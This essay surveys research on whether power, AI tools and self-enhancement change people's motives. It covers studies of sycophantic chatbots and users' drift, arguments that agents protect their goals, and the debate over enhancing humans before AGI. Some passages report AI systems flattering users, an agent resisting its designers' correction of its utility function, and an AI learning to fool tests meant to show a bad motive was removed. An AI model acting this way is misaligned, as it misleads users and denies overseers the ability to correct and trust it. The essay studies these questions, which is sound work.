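Delegation changes what people can get done, and advice from a chatbot could also change what they want. The clearest experiments on this are about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 AI models posts from an internet forum, using only posts where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

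Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half the participants had a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the others had one that did not. Afterwards, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt more justified, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10%. In a similar study, 804 people read about an imaginary conflict, and flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 28%. The research, published in *Science*, included three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

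The flattering chatbot might have made people less willing to apologise only by changing their beliefs, without making them care less about the other person. Someone who thinks she did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, however much she loves her sister. Some of the gap might also come from the other chatbot, which challenged people and may have made them more conciliatory than they would have been on their own. Without a group who talked to neither chatbot, it's impossible to say how much of the difference came from flattery.

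In a further analysis, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view. A person who got all her advice from such a chatbot might gradually stop thinking about what other people want, which in practice would look a lot like selfishness. She might not look for better advice, either. Participants rated the flattering answers higher in quality, trusted that chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

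AI advisers could work differently. Erler and Müller describe proposals for two kinds. One would take a person's stated values and work out what they imply in a particular situation. This would help her act on what she already cares about. The other would question her, as Socrates did, until she had thought the matter through. This might change her values, but in ways she would be more likely to endorse. They also warn that a company could design an adviser to steer users toward whatever benefits the company. Since people seem to prefer flattery, a company could do harm even by just giving its customers what they like.

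### Opinions that come from the tool

Writing assistants can influence people who never ask for advice. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant's slant showed up in their posts and influenced their answers to a later survey about their own attitudes.

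*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this might happen. People writing alone search their memories for something to say, while those using an assistant spend more of their time judging and developing its suggestions. A man who would have remembered how social media helped him find an old friend may not think of it if the assistant first suggests a sentence about teenage anxiety.

People's writing doesn't always reflect what they think when they use AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI writing tools change readers' impressions of writers and their views. If these tools pushed many people's writing in the same direction, a society's values could seem to be changing even if they weren't.

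Even a real change of opinion about social media is probably not a change in final values. A mother who decides that social media harms teenagers may still want her children to be happy. None of these experiments shows that an assistant can change what someone wants for its own sake.

### Real conversations

Experiments show what AI can do to people in sessions researchers design. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations.

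They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who repeatedly asks whether she is a good person, and treats the answer as final, creates an opportunity for the AI's values to replace her own.

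Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Milder cases were much more common in some areas. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, including emojis and instructions on when to send them, and seem to have sent the messages they were given.

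Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, often acting on them. In about 1 in 5,600, users had acted against their own values, and some of them regretted sending a message that didn't sound like them. The researchers found no case where a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that wasn't her own.

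That last result is less reassuring than it seems. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret taking an AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. More fundamentally, regret shows that a person's earlier values have survived. If an AI had completely changed what she cared about, she would be pleased with the result, and her conversations would contain no complaint. So the study is much better at finding people who acted against their values than people whose values had changed.

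Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also made up a larger share of those users chose to rate in late 2025 than in late 2024. Sharma and colleagues don't know why the share rose, but one possibility is that different sorts of people were leaving ratings.

### Cognitive and behavioural drift

All of this concerns single sessions or conversations, but many people now talk to an AI every day. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose an account of how this might affect people over time. They define cognitive drift as a gradual change in what someone believes, how she interprets things and how much evidence she needs before she is confident. Behavioural drift is the resulting change in what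 she does, such as checking fewer facts or handing over more decisions.

The proposed mechanism is a loop. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are trying to push him out. He asks a chatbot why they are excluding him, which assumes that they are. The chatbot adapts to his concerns and helps him develop the idea. He finds the answer fluent and sensible, which makes him more confident although he has learned nothing new about them. His next question is narrower, and the possibility that they are just busy gradually drops out of the conversation. Eventually he stops having lunch with them, and they start to avoid him.

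A friend might have interrupted this drift by looking doubtful or getting bored. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that people's sense of when to trust their own thinking suits a world in which others disagree with them and mistakes become visible over time. A chatbot that usually agrees and can continue the conversation indefinitely provides few of those signals. They also expect the drift to spread. For example, one person's AI-supported certainty about politics could lower the standard of evidence for a whole family.

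Only parts of this account have direct evidence behind them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Chatbots take users' side more than other people do | Measured in 11 models |
| One conversation can make users surer that they are right | Measured immediately afterwards |
| Users like chatbots that do this | Measured through ratings and stated intentions |
| The effects build up over months of use | Conjecture |
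| The changes spread to people who don't use AI | Conjecture |
| Users' final values change | Conjecture, and not part of the definition of drift |

The most important claim is that the effects build up. In the experiment with real conflicts, one conversation with a flattering chatbot lowered willingness to make amends by about half a point, from an average of roughly 5 out of 7. If every conversation had the same effect and it never wore off, about eight conversations would take an average person to the bottom of the scale. But if the effect disappeared overnight, a person could have one conversation a day for a thousand days and end up where they started. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, but researchers measured each person only once, so the experiments can't narrow the range.

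This kind of drift also differs from value drift. The man with the suspicious mind still wants his colleagues to respect him, but his beliefs and habits have changed. He would be horrified to learn that he had caused the problem himself. But beliefs and habits can eventually affect values, and after a few years of eating alone, he may really stop caring about his colleagues.

Lopez-Lopez and colleagues suggest simple defences, such as asking the chatbot for the strongest counterargument, treating repeated rewording of a question as a sign to stop, and waiting before acting on anything important. These might work for someone who already suspects a problem, but they are less likely to help the people most at risk, who by this account don't notice that anything has changed.

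### Magnified or changed

The findings on delegation and windfalls best fit the idea that power, money and AI tools magnify existing motives. People who cheated with the dial already wanted the money, and delegating to the machine removed an obstacle. Most recipients of $10,000 seem to have done more of what they already wanted to do, including helping people they cared about. The lottery winners' dislike of estate taxes also makes sense as ordinary self-interest in people who have become richer.

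Evidence for changed motives is thinner. It includes the decline in leaders' moral reasoning and the British winners' loss of egalitarian feeling. Both could be rationalisations, in which people take what they want and then adjust their principles to match. But rationalisations can last, and a winner who tells himself for twenty years that the poor are lazy will probably come to believe it, which may affect who he leaves his money to.

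The experiments on real power fit both views. The leaders' choices changed more than they would have if the leaders had given followers' total losses a fixed weight, but guilt that doesn't grow with the size of the theft would produce much the same result. The evidence on flattering chatbots is also ambiguous, because they change users' beliefs about who was wrong and also draw attention away from the other person. Correcting a user's beliefs would show which effect matters more. If she apologised to her sister as soon as she learned that her sister had been right, the chatbot had misled her without making her care less.

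The magnification view fits these findings best if motives include the wish to think well of yourself and to have other people's approval. Many people who don't care much about strangers stay honest because of these wishes. Power and AI tools can both weaken this effect without weakening the wishes themselves, so a person who gains new abilities may behave much worse even though her motives haven't changed.

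## Whether people who could edit their own motives would keep them

Power and AI tools mostly affect what people can do, but a more advanced enhancement might let people adjust what they want, perhaps by setting an implant to make them more patient or less jealous. Hibbard's warning about selfish people moving into machines assumes they would keep their selfishness even if they could remove it. A well-known argument supports this assumption and also applies to generous people.

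### Why an agent would keep its goals

The argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who made it about AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he says that advanced AI systems will tend to protect their own goals unless their designers counteract this tendency. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a book-loving system that a malicious arsonist persuades to start burning books. By the system's original standards, burning books would be worse than doing nothing, so it has good reason to guard against such changes. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and applies it only to final goals.

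Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. The LessWrong entry *Preference stability* explains that Gandhi refuses the pill because he expects that he would then commit murders, and he thinks murder is bad. It doesn't matter to him that he would be glad afterward to have taken it.

By the same logic, a selfish person should refuse a pill that would make her kinder. The person in the earlier example gives others' gains a weight, *a*, of 0.25, and keeps her 4 units instead of sharing. A pill that raised her weight to 0.6 would make her share, but by her present standards sharing is worth half a unit less than keeping. Goal preservation is good only when a person's existing values are good, because it protects bad values too.

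Of the four kinds of exception Bostrom lists, the most important for self-interest arises when others can see an agent's goals. People might refuse to do business with someone who would cheat them when it benefited her, so she could have a selfish reason to make herself care about keeping promises for its own sake. The same reasoning can also favour vengefulness. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the point that an agent might add a desire to retaliate, even when doing so would harm it, to deter attackers.

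An agent might also change its goals because others care what its goals are, as when someone tries to become more religious to please her husband. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be compassionate. The woman at 0.25 who would rather be at 0.5 has such a goal, so she could take a well-chosen kindness pill without contradicting herself. Finally, an agent might delete a goal that takes up too much memory and will probably never matter, though this is more likely in a computer than in a person.

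### What the argument requires

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves when the argument works and when it fails. Its example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets points for winning. The AI discovers a command that would rewrite its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, so that every outcome gets the maximum score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future.

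Suppose the AI can score between 0 and 1 each turn, and each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before. A steady score of *p* is worth *p*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*p*. Suppose also that the AI averages 0.6 while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it has stopped caring. The table shows how three kinds of agent would value the future from the turn after the change. The labels come from Everitt and colleagues, but the numbers are invented.

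| Kind of agent | Keep the goal | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: scores the future by the goals it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant: uses its present goals but assumes it will go on playing as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic: uses its present goals and foresees how its play will change | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping its goal and rewriting it, so it might rewrite it by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse to rewrite its goal.

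Hibbard proved an earlier version of this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues show that the result holds without this restriction. Even a realistic agent that settles ties at random will make only changes that are harmless as judged by its original goal.

Keeping your goals therefore requires both judging the future by your present values and foreseeing what a change will do to you. The proof assumes that the agent knows the effects of every modification, but people don't. Someone who takes levodopa to control a tremor is unlikely to expect it to affect how much she cares about a stranger's pain, though the single-dose experiment suggests it might. *Preference stability* also concedes that less advanced agents might want to improve themselves without changing their goals but not know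 how.

The realistic agent will also resist its designers if they try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If they meant its goals to improve as it learned, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. The human equivalent is a woman who refuses to meet her niece because she suspects she would come to love her. A person who guarded her present values that strictly would prevent growth as well as value drift.

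### Twenty small upgrades

People who would refuse a large change may accept it in instalments. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi being offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. The deal seems good, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. Perhaps the original Gandhi would be willing to take five pills and no more. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has only 95% of the original's reluctance, and would be comfortable going down to 90%. If each new Gandhi reasons this way, he eventually becomes a murderer.

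Concern for others can slip away in the same manner, as in the earlier example of ten small enhancements. If twenty upgrades each cut a weight of 0.25 by 5%, it ends at 0.25 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.09. The slider from Qi and colleagues, on which position *x* costs a person *cx*² and gives her partner 2*cx*, helps explain why each cut seems harmless. If an upgrade changed her weight from *a* to *b*, she would move from position *a* to position *b*, and by her present standards she would lose

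*c*(*a* − *b*)².

Because the loss depends on the square of the change, a change half as large costs only a quarter as much.

Suppose *c* is 100 and she will use the slider once, after her last upgrade. The first upgrade lowers her weight to 0.2375, a loss of less than 0.02 by her present standards. If each upgrade also brings a benefit worth 0.05, such as a slightly better memory, she will accept it, and the same comparison favours every later upgrade. But by her original weight, the twenty upgrades bring a total loss of 2.57 and benefits worth only 1. Before the upgrades, she would have given up 6.25 units so that her partner could have 50. Afterwards she gives up 0.8, and her partner gets 18.

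This doesn't contradict the proof, because her mistake is to treat each upgrade as if it were the last. By her original standards, the best number to take is two. She would stop there if she and her later selves could foresee everything and refusing one upgrade ended the offers. After two, she would see that accepting a third would lead her to take seven in total, and she wouldn't think the extra five were worth it. Real people can't predict themselves so precisely, so they would need cruder ways to stop.

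### Commitments that could stop the slide

Alexander suggests that Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but the oath makes it stand out as the place to stop. The danger is that after taking five pills, Gandhi will want to make the same kind of promise about ten.

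People already have some practice at managing their own motives. Alexander describes playing a computer game late at night and deciding, every ten minutes, that ten more minutes won't matter. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people naturally mistrust their future selves because they value immediate rewards so heavily, whereas standard economic theory assumes that their motives stay consistent unless they learn something new. Someone who stays up playing until dawn usually regrets it the next day, which helps her set a firmer rule, but someone whose values had changed might have no regrets.

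An outside check could help. A commenter on the essay *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026) proposes that a person leave behind an earlier version of herself, with the power to inspect the new version and undo its changes. This could work for a whole brain emulation, which is easy to copy. A living person could instead ask a clinic to test her on the slider after each upgrade and reverse that upgrade if her weight fell below 0.2. In the example, the clinic would reverse the fifth upgrade.

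The check works only if the upgraded person is honest with her examiners, and she may be clever enough to fool them. The commenter also thinks some version of the person must be able to change the rules, or the rules will become a "stupid broken formality". But a later self who can change the rules can also weaken them. A fixed limit would stop her from drifting into selfishness, but a similar limit on the other side would stop her from becoming kinder than she had thought possible. I would be more comfortable with a delay than a permanent ban, because it gives her time to notice a change without ruling out improvement.

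### People with conflicting desires

The proof is about agents with a single utility function, which people don't seem to have. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes ordinary desires from desires about desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants the craving not to control him. If he could edit his motives, he would delete the craving, and it would be strange to object that he had failed to preserve his goals.

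A LessWrong post by erratio compares Gandhi's refusal with that of a depressed man who turns down a cure by the same reasoning. Frankfurt's distinction helps explain why only the second refusal seems like a mistake. Gandhi is glad to be a pacifist, while most depressed people wish they weren't depressed. But some may believe that their gloom is the only honest response to the world, and the distinction gives them no reason to accept the cure.

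People's desires about their own motives can also favour selfishness. A nurse worn out by pity may wish she cared less about her patients, and a manager may see his guilt about firing people as a weakness. In the experiments on delegation, many people seem to have stayed honest because lying felt bad. Someone who could remove that feeling might decide he was better off without it, even if he didn't want to become a worse person.

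People also choose to change their values without any special technology. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Perhaps she has always wanted to be someone who loves a child, or she wants to experience being a parent and accepts the new values as part of it. She may also not know exactly what her final values are, which makes them hard to protect.

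### Choosing a more satisfying outlook

Economists have a model of such choices. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people adopt worldviews that affect how much satisfaction they get from what they do. A person considering a new worldview values her future as

(1 − *λ*) × satisfaction under the new worldview + *λ* × satisfaction under the present one.

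The lower *λ* is, the more flexible she is. When *λ* is 1, she judges entirely by her present values, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, and when it is 0, she judges entirely by her future ones, like their hedonistic agent. Most people are presumably in between.

Suppose a woman spends her weekends helping a disabled neighbour. She rates this at 6 and a weekend of leisure at 2. If she adopted a more easygoing outlook, she would rate helping at 7 and leisure at 9. With a *λ* of 0.5, her new and current ratings count equally, so changing her outlook and choosing leisure scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.5. This is less than the 6 she gives helping now, so she won't make the change all at once.

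But Bernheim and colleagues prove that when one worldview makes every option more satisfying, people eventually adopt it at any *λ* below 1. The woman first becomes slightly more easygoing. She still helps her neighbour and enjoys it more, but her new outlook makes the next step more appealing than it was before, and eventually she stops helping. Unlike Gandhi, she can foresee all this, but she can't rely on her later selves not to change further. If she could also choose her own *λ*, she would make herself as inflexible as possible while she still preferred helping, though this would only slow the change.

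The result is different if no outlook is better in every way. If nobody with another worldview would enjoy helping the neighbour as much as she does, a high enough *λ* keeps her outlook unchanged. So under this model, people who can edit themselves will tend toward whatever outlook is most satisfying, which could be generous rather than selfish, since many people enjoy helping. The worry is that caring about others also exposes people to distress, and those who could easily edit their motives would be tempted to remove that distress.

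### What people say they would change

Surveys suggest that people are protective of their moral traits. Sandberg's figure that only 9% of students would enhance their kindness comes from Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*. In its four studies, young, healthy people were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people considered fundamental to who they are than traits such as memory. Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain this, because people's views on whether an enhancement was morally acceptable predicted whether they wanted it legal, but not whether they would take it.

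Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found a likely reason in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014). Across five experiments, people treated moral traits as more important to someone's identity than any other part of the mind, including memory. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), they surveyed 248 relatives of patients with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character did more than memory loss to make relatives feel that the patient had become a different person.

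In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people how much they wanted to change various traits. People were less interested in changing traits such as honesty and compassion than in changing their anxiety or productivity, even after Sun and Goodwin accounted for how highly people already rated themselves.

This is roughly what goal preservation predicts, but it has other possible explanations. Someone may turn down a kindness pill because she thinks she is kind enough, or because she expects others to exploit kinder people. The surveys also provide more evidence about becoming better than about becoming worse, and hardly anyone would admit to wanting less compassion. People's answers about an imaginary pill may also be a poor guide to what they would do if all their colleagues were taking it.

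People's reluctance to enhance fundamental traits may also be easy to overcome. When Riis and colleagues showed people advertisements that presented a drug as helping them be who they really were, the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. A company could describe almost any change this way, including one that made people more ruthless.

### Whether introspection makes values stable

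*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful about radical enhancement. It argues that AI is hard to control partly because its designers can't understand what goes on inside it, whereas people have some direct access to their own minds. Someone who became more intelligent and better at introspection could notice her values changing, work out why and correct them. She could also use neuroscience and evolutionary psychology to recognise common biases, such as the tendency to care less about outsiders.

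The essay adds that many traps would limit the damage by making people less capable. It mentions a patient who could press a button to stimulate an electrode in her brain, and who did so for pleasure until she neglected her obligations. Someone in that condition is unlikely to take over the world. But the author accepts that other changes, such as losing empathy for outsiders, would leave a person just as capable and much more dangerous.

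The author makes other concessions that weaken the argument further. The author says people today are bad at keeping their values stable when they gain power, and that few even try. Knowing what you want to feel also doesn't make you able to feel it, as depressed people discover. The essay has no settled design for an implant that would greatly increase intelligence while preserving introspection, and no tools for dealing with traps nobody has predicted. To reduce the risk, the author suggests choosing people with long records of helping others, and enhancing them in groups so that no one person can go off in a strange direction.

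The essay also uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, to mean something like a willingness to use great power to give humanity time to reflect, while interfering with its culture as little as possible. A person could do this even if many of her values had changed, while a selfish person might never consider it even if all of her values stayed the same.

The commenter who suggested leaving an earlier self in charge doubts that any formula for safe self-improvement exists, and thinks people would have to examine each change carefully and keep improving their methods as they went. The commenter also worries that general kindness could develop into a theory that existing people should make way for happier beings. The essay's author replies that a kind person probably wouldn't kill anyone for that reason, because killing isn't kind. This is reassuring about ordinary kindness, but it assumes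 that the enhanced person would still understand kindness in the ordinary way, which is the point in dispute.

In the proof's terms, better introspection would mainly improve foresight. That could prevent many accidents, such as taking a memory drug without noticing that it makes you colder. But it wouldn't ensure that people judged the future by their present values. A manager who understood his guilt perfectly might find it easier to remove, and the woman in Bernheim and colleagues' model changes despite foreseeing every step. Introspection therefore makes values more stable in people who want to keep them, but could make them less stable in people who don't.

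The commenter thinks a history of keeping difficult promises, especially with no expectation of reward, may be a better sign than kindness. The commenter compares the problem to staying committed to a partner while both people change. Couples can grow together, however, whereas a radically enhanced person would have to go on caring about people she could no longer work with as equals. A promise might help her do that by giving her a reason to look after them even when she no longer enjoyed their company.

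## Whether to enhance people before building AGI

Some of the people most afraid of AI want to halt work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until humans enhanced to be much cleverer have worked out how to make it safe. The plan would give those humans enormous influence, so its outcome would depend heavily on what they wanted. Critics think enhanced humans would be at least as dangerous as an AI and harder to correct.

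### Yudkowsky's proposal

The smarter humans would work on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think alignment is solvable but too hard for anyone alive. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had found the secret of making gold. Yudkowsky and Soares think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves. They consider this essential because a failed attempt at superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

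Yudkowsky and Soares trust enhanced researchers because humans come "pre-aligned". The cleverest humans have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and a modest enhancement would leave the brain's structure and emotions much as they are. They accept that enhanced researchers might try to seize power, but think the risk is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic at the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in an institution with good incentives. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that people have some chance of telling who is kind and who is a bit of a sociopath.

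These safeguards suit adults much better than embryos, because an institution can find out how a 40-year-old has treated other people before it offers her an implant. An embryo has no past behavior to check, and the most promising enhancement methods work on embryos.

### Benson-Tilsen's case

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and concluded that he wasn't clever enough to solve alignment. According to Mother Jones (2026), he doesn't think anybody is. In 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that human intelligence amplification would make AGI less likely to kill everyone. He admits he believes this partly because Yudkowsky does.

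One of Benson-Tilsen's own arguments applies Bostrom's reversal test. He thinks making people less intelligent clearly wouldn't reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if people already had exactly the safest level of intelligence. So making them more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

The first step is less obvious than Benson-Tilsen suggests. He assumes that AGI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. A less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build AGI, or never build it, so someone who shares his fears could reasonably answer yes to his first question.

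He also argues that achieving good outcomes takes more ideas than causing bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient takes years of training. Similarly, getting useful power from nuclear material is harder than making it melt down. Someone trying to build AGI can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure, whereas someone trying to make it safe may get only one attempt and has to understand the problem in advance. Extra brainpower should therefore help people attempting good things more than people attempting bad ones.

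Persson and Savulescu also believe that harming is easier than helping, but they conclude that cognitive enhancement is dangerous. Either conclusion can be right, depending on which harms people can already do. Suppose causing some harm takes 10 units of ability and preventing it takes 14. If people are at 11, they can already do the harm, so raising them to 15 adds only the defence. If they are at 8, raising them to 12 makes the harm possible without the defence. Humanity is in the first case with nuclear weapons. It may still be in the second with AGI, though perhaps not for much longer. While it is in the second, a moderate enhancement would be worse than none or a very large one.

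Benson-Tilsen expects enhancement to weaken the motive for building AGI as well. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, there would be less reason to risk building a machine that might do it. He also thinks smarter AI researchers would find it harder to ignore the danger of what they were making.

All this assumes enhancement is widely available. If only a few people had it, they could use it to escape the rules everyone else lives by, or someone unscrupulous could take control of it. Benson-Tilsen thinks when everyone becomes more capable, the decent majority gets better at restraining the rest. But when Mother Jones asked him what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology, he said he hadn't thought about it much.

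Wide access also conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's safeguards, because nobody can reserve enhancement for visibly altruistic people if it is open to everyone.

### What could go wrong

Benson-Tilsen then wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), a long list of reasons why he might be mistaken. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him real pause.

The simplest objection is that enhancement might speed up everything, including AGI. Suppose AGI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 10 years and the solution in 30, so AGI would still come first. To reverse the order, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than three times as much as it sped up AGI. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect it to speed up AGI more. AGI researchers can run many experiments at once and build on partial successes.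 Alignment depends more on patience, humility and good judgement, which may not rise much with IQ.

Other items on the list concern values. The first people to use a controversial technology might be unusually reckless, overconfident or selfish, and parents who used it might pass those attitudes on. Other people might persecute enhanced children, who could become antisocial in response. Teachers and parents might find it harder to instil values in children much cleverer than themselves, or to tell when those children were lying. Society's values change slowly because people need time to reflect and persuade each other, and higher IQs wouldn't speed this up much.

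Benson-Tilsen also answers his own reversal test. Laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could disrupt them even if a cleverer society would eventually be safer. This seems right and is a good reason to enhance people gradually.

The objection most closely related to moral enhancement is that people might become "more capable but not wiser". A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength could do a lot of damage unless she also gained an adult's self-control. Likewise, raising IQ alone could be harmful if people are already too good at inventing dangerous technology. In his earlier post, Benson-Tilsen had replied that wisdom and judgement are difficult mental tasks, which more brainpower would help with. That is partly true, but people can know what they should do and still lack the self-control to do it, as three-year-olds often do when they hit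 someone.

### Wei Dai's doubt

The computer scientist Wei Dai raised a related problem in a comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If his own IQ is 145, he wrote, about 11 million people are cleverer than he is, and almost none of them are doing anything about the danger from AI. He gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. Ten years ago they might not have thought about the danger, but that is no longer an excuse. Wei Dai concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see what matters most and act on it, rises surprisingly little with intelligence. Enhancement might then do little to improve strategic competence, humanity's worst weakness, while creating more problems for people to handle.

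The figure of 11 million is too high, because it assumes that the whole world has the average IQ of the rich countries on which the tests are based. After another commenter pointed this out, Wei Dai gave estimates from 1 million to 7.5 million. The lower estimates hardly affect his argument, since even a million people is a lot.

A bigger weakness is that he doesn't compare clever people with everyone else. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people with IQs above 145 works on AI risk, compared with 1 in a million people of average intelligence. Almost nobody in either group works on it, but the clever people are a hundred times more likely to. Some of them may also have thought about AI and decided that the danger is small or that someone else is better placed to help, which isn't incompetence and may not be a failing at all. Still, the comment shows that most people wouldn't work on AI risk even if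 their IQs were raised to 145.

### Millidge's case against enhanced humans

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He imagines laboratories producing huge numbers of embryos, selecting and editing them over many rounds, and growing the best in artificial wombs. He guesses each child might cost about $100,000. A trillion dollars, the scale of spending on data centres, would pay for 10 million children a year, about as many as are born in China. Everyone else would soon depend on the decisions these people made.

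He argues that humans are already the worst case that alignment researchers worry about. They have innate drives for survival, power, pleasure and status, which often conflict with the common good. Clever sociopaths can behave well for years while planning a betrayal. He adds that wealth and power tend to corrupt people, and the experiments on leaders give some support for this claim.

Millidge then compares how much control people have over the two kinds of mind.

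| | AI | Enhanced human |
|---|---|---|
| How it learns | Designers know the training data and learning method | Nobody knows how the brain learns its values |
| Reading its thoughts | Often possible, perhaps without the AI knowing | Crude, and the person notices |
| Controlling its experience | Can live entirely in simulations | Grows up in the world and may reject what adults teach |
| Undoing a mistake | Pause it or restore an earlier version | Impossible |
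| Changing a particular motive | Retraining or direct edits | Very imprecise |
| Making more of a good one | Exact copies | Even clones would differ |

Researchers can train many AIs and compare them, but testing whether a set of genes makes people trustworthy would take about 20 years and raise serious ethical problems. Millidge asks what anyone would do if 10% of a generation turned out to be brilliant sociopaths. Selecting for kindness as well as intelligence might help, but there are too few extremely kind or extremely intelligent people to show what effects the genes for either trait would have at those extremes.

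Much of the table describes control that developers hope to have. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers' "inability to understand models' internal mechanisms" made it hard to rule out deception (quoted in Mother Jones). Millidge concedes that when retraining seems to have removed a bad motive, the AI may have learned to fool the test.

Millidge also rejects the idea that only humans can have human values. He thinks the morals people most want an AI to share are mainly cultural. Societies developed them to keep the peace, often against people's selfish instincts, and pass them on through language. A language model can therefore learn them from text, and he thinks existing models already understand them very well. He doesn't think being human keeps values stable, either. People in most past societies would regard modern values as a disaster, and he sees no reason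 the values of enhanced people wouldn't drift as far.

He grants that enhancement has one advantage: it will take decades. People would have time to study the brain, and the first enhanced children would give 10 to 20 years' warning. But if neuroscience advanced far enough for people to read and correct human motives, it might also let them build AGI or copy minds into computers, and then nobody would need the enhanced humans.

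### The reply to Millidge

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a reply by kh, lists many other advantages of enhancing humans. The main one is that similar beings tend to have similar values. If existing humans have fairly good values, slightly modified humans who grow up in slightly modified societies should have fairly good values too. An AI is a new kind of mind with a very different upbringing, so there is much less reason to expect its values to be good.

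Similarity also has practical benefits. Enhanced people would need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, so they couldn't easily make the planet unlivable for others without harming themselves. A law that protected ordinary parents from being cheated by their enhanced children would protect other ordinary people too. kh expects power to be more evenly spread than with AI, because enhanced children would belong to many families and countries, while one company could own millions of copies of an AI. Change would also be slower, giving governments time to respond.

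One commenter on the reply wouldn't mind if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99% could deal with them. The 99% might well prevent a psychopath from taking over the world, but the argument is weaker against Persson and Savulescu's worry that a single person could cause a catastrophe. At the rate Millidge imagines, 1% would be 100,000 extremely clever new psychopaths a year.

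Some of what kh values has little to do with how well enhanced people would treat others. The reply says that if enhanced people killed everyone else, this would be very bad but "still a human future". A human future wouldn't help the people they killed, and someone who cares more about kindness than about species might prefer a kind AI.

Benson-Tilsen would limit value drift by choosing the right enhancement method. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he judges whole brain emulation much more likely to distort values than other methods, which start from a normal human brain and modify it. Structures deep in the brain are especially important for values, but they are more varied and so harder to model, and programmers would have to fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. He favours changing the genes of embryos, and would aim for people about seven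 standard deviations above average in intelligence, because going further would be an unnecessary risk.

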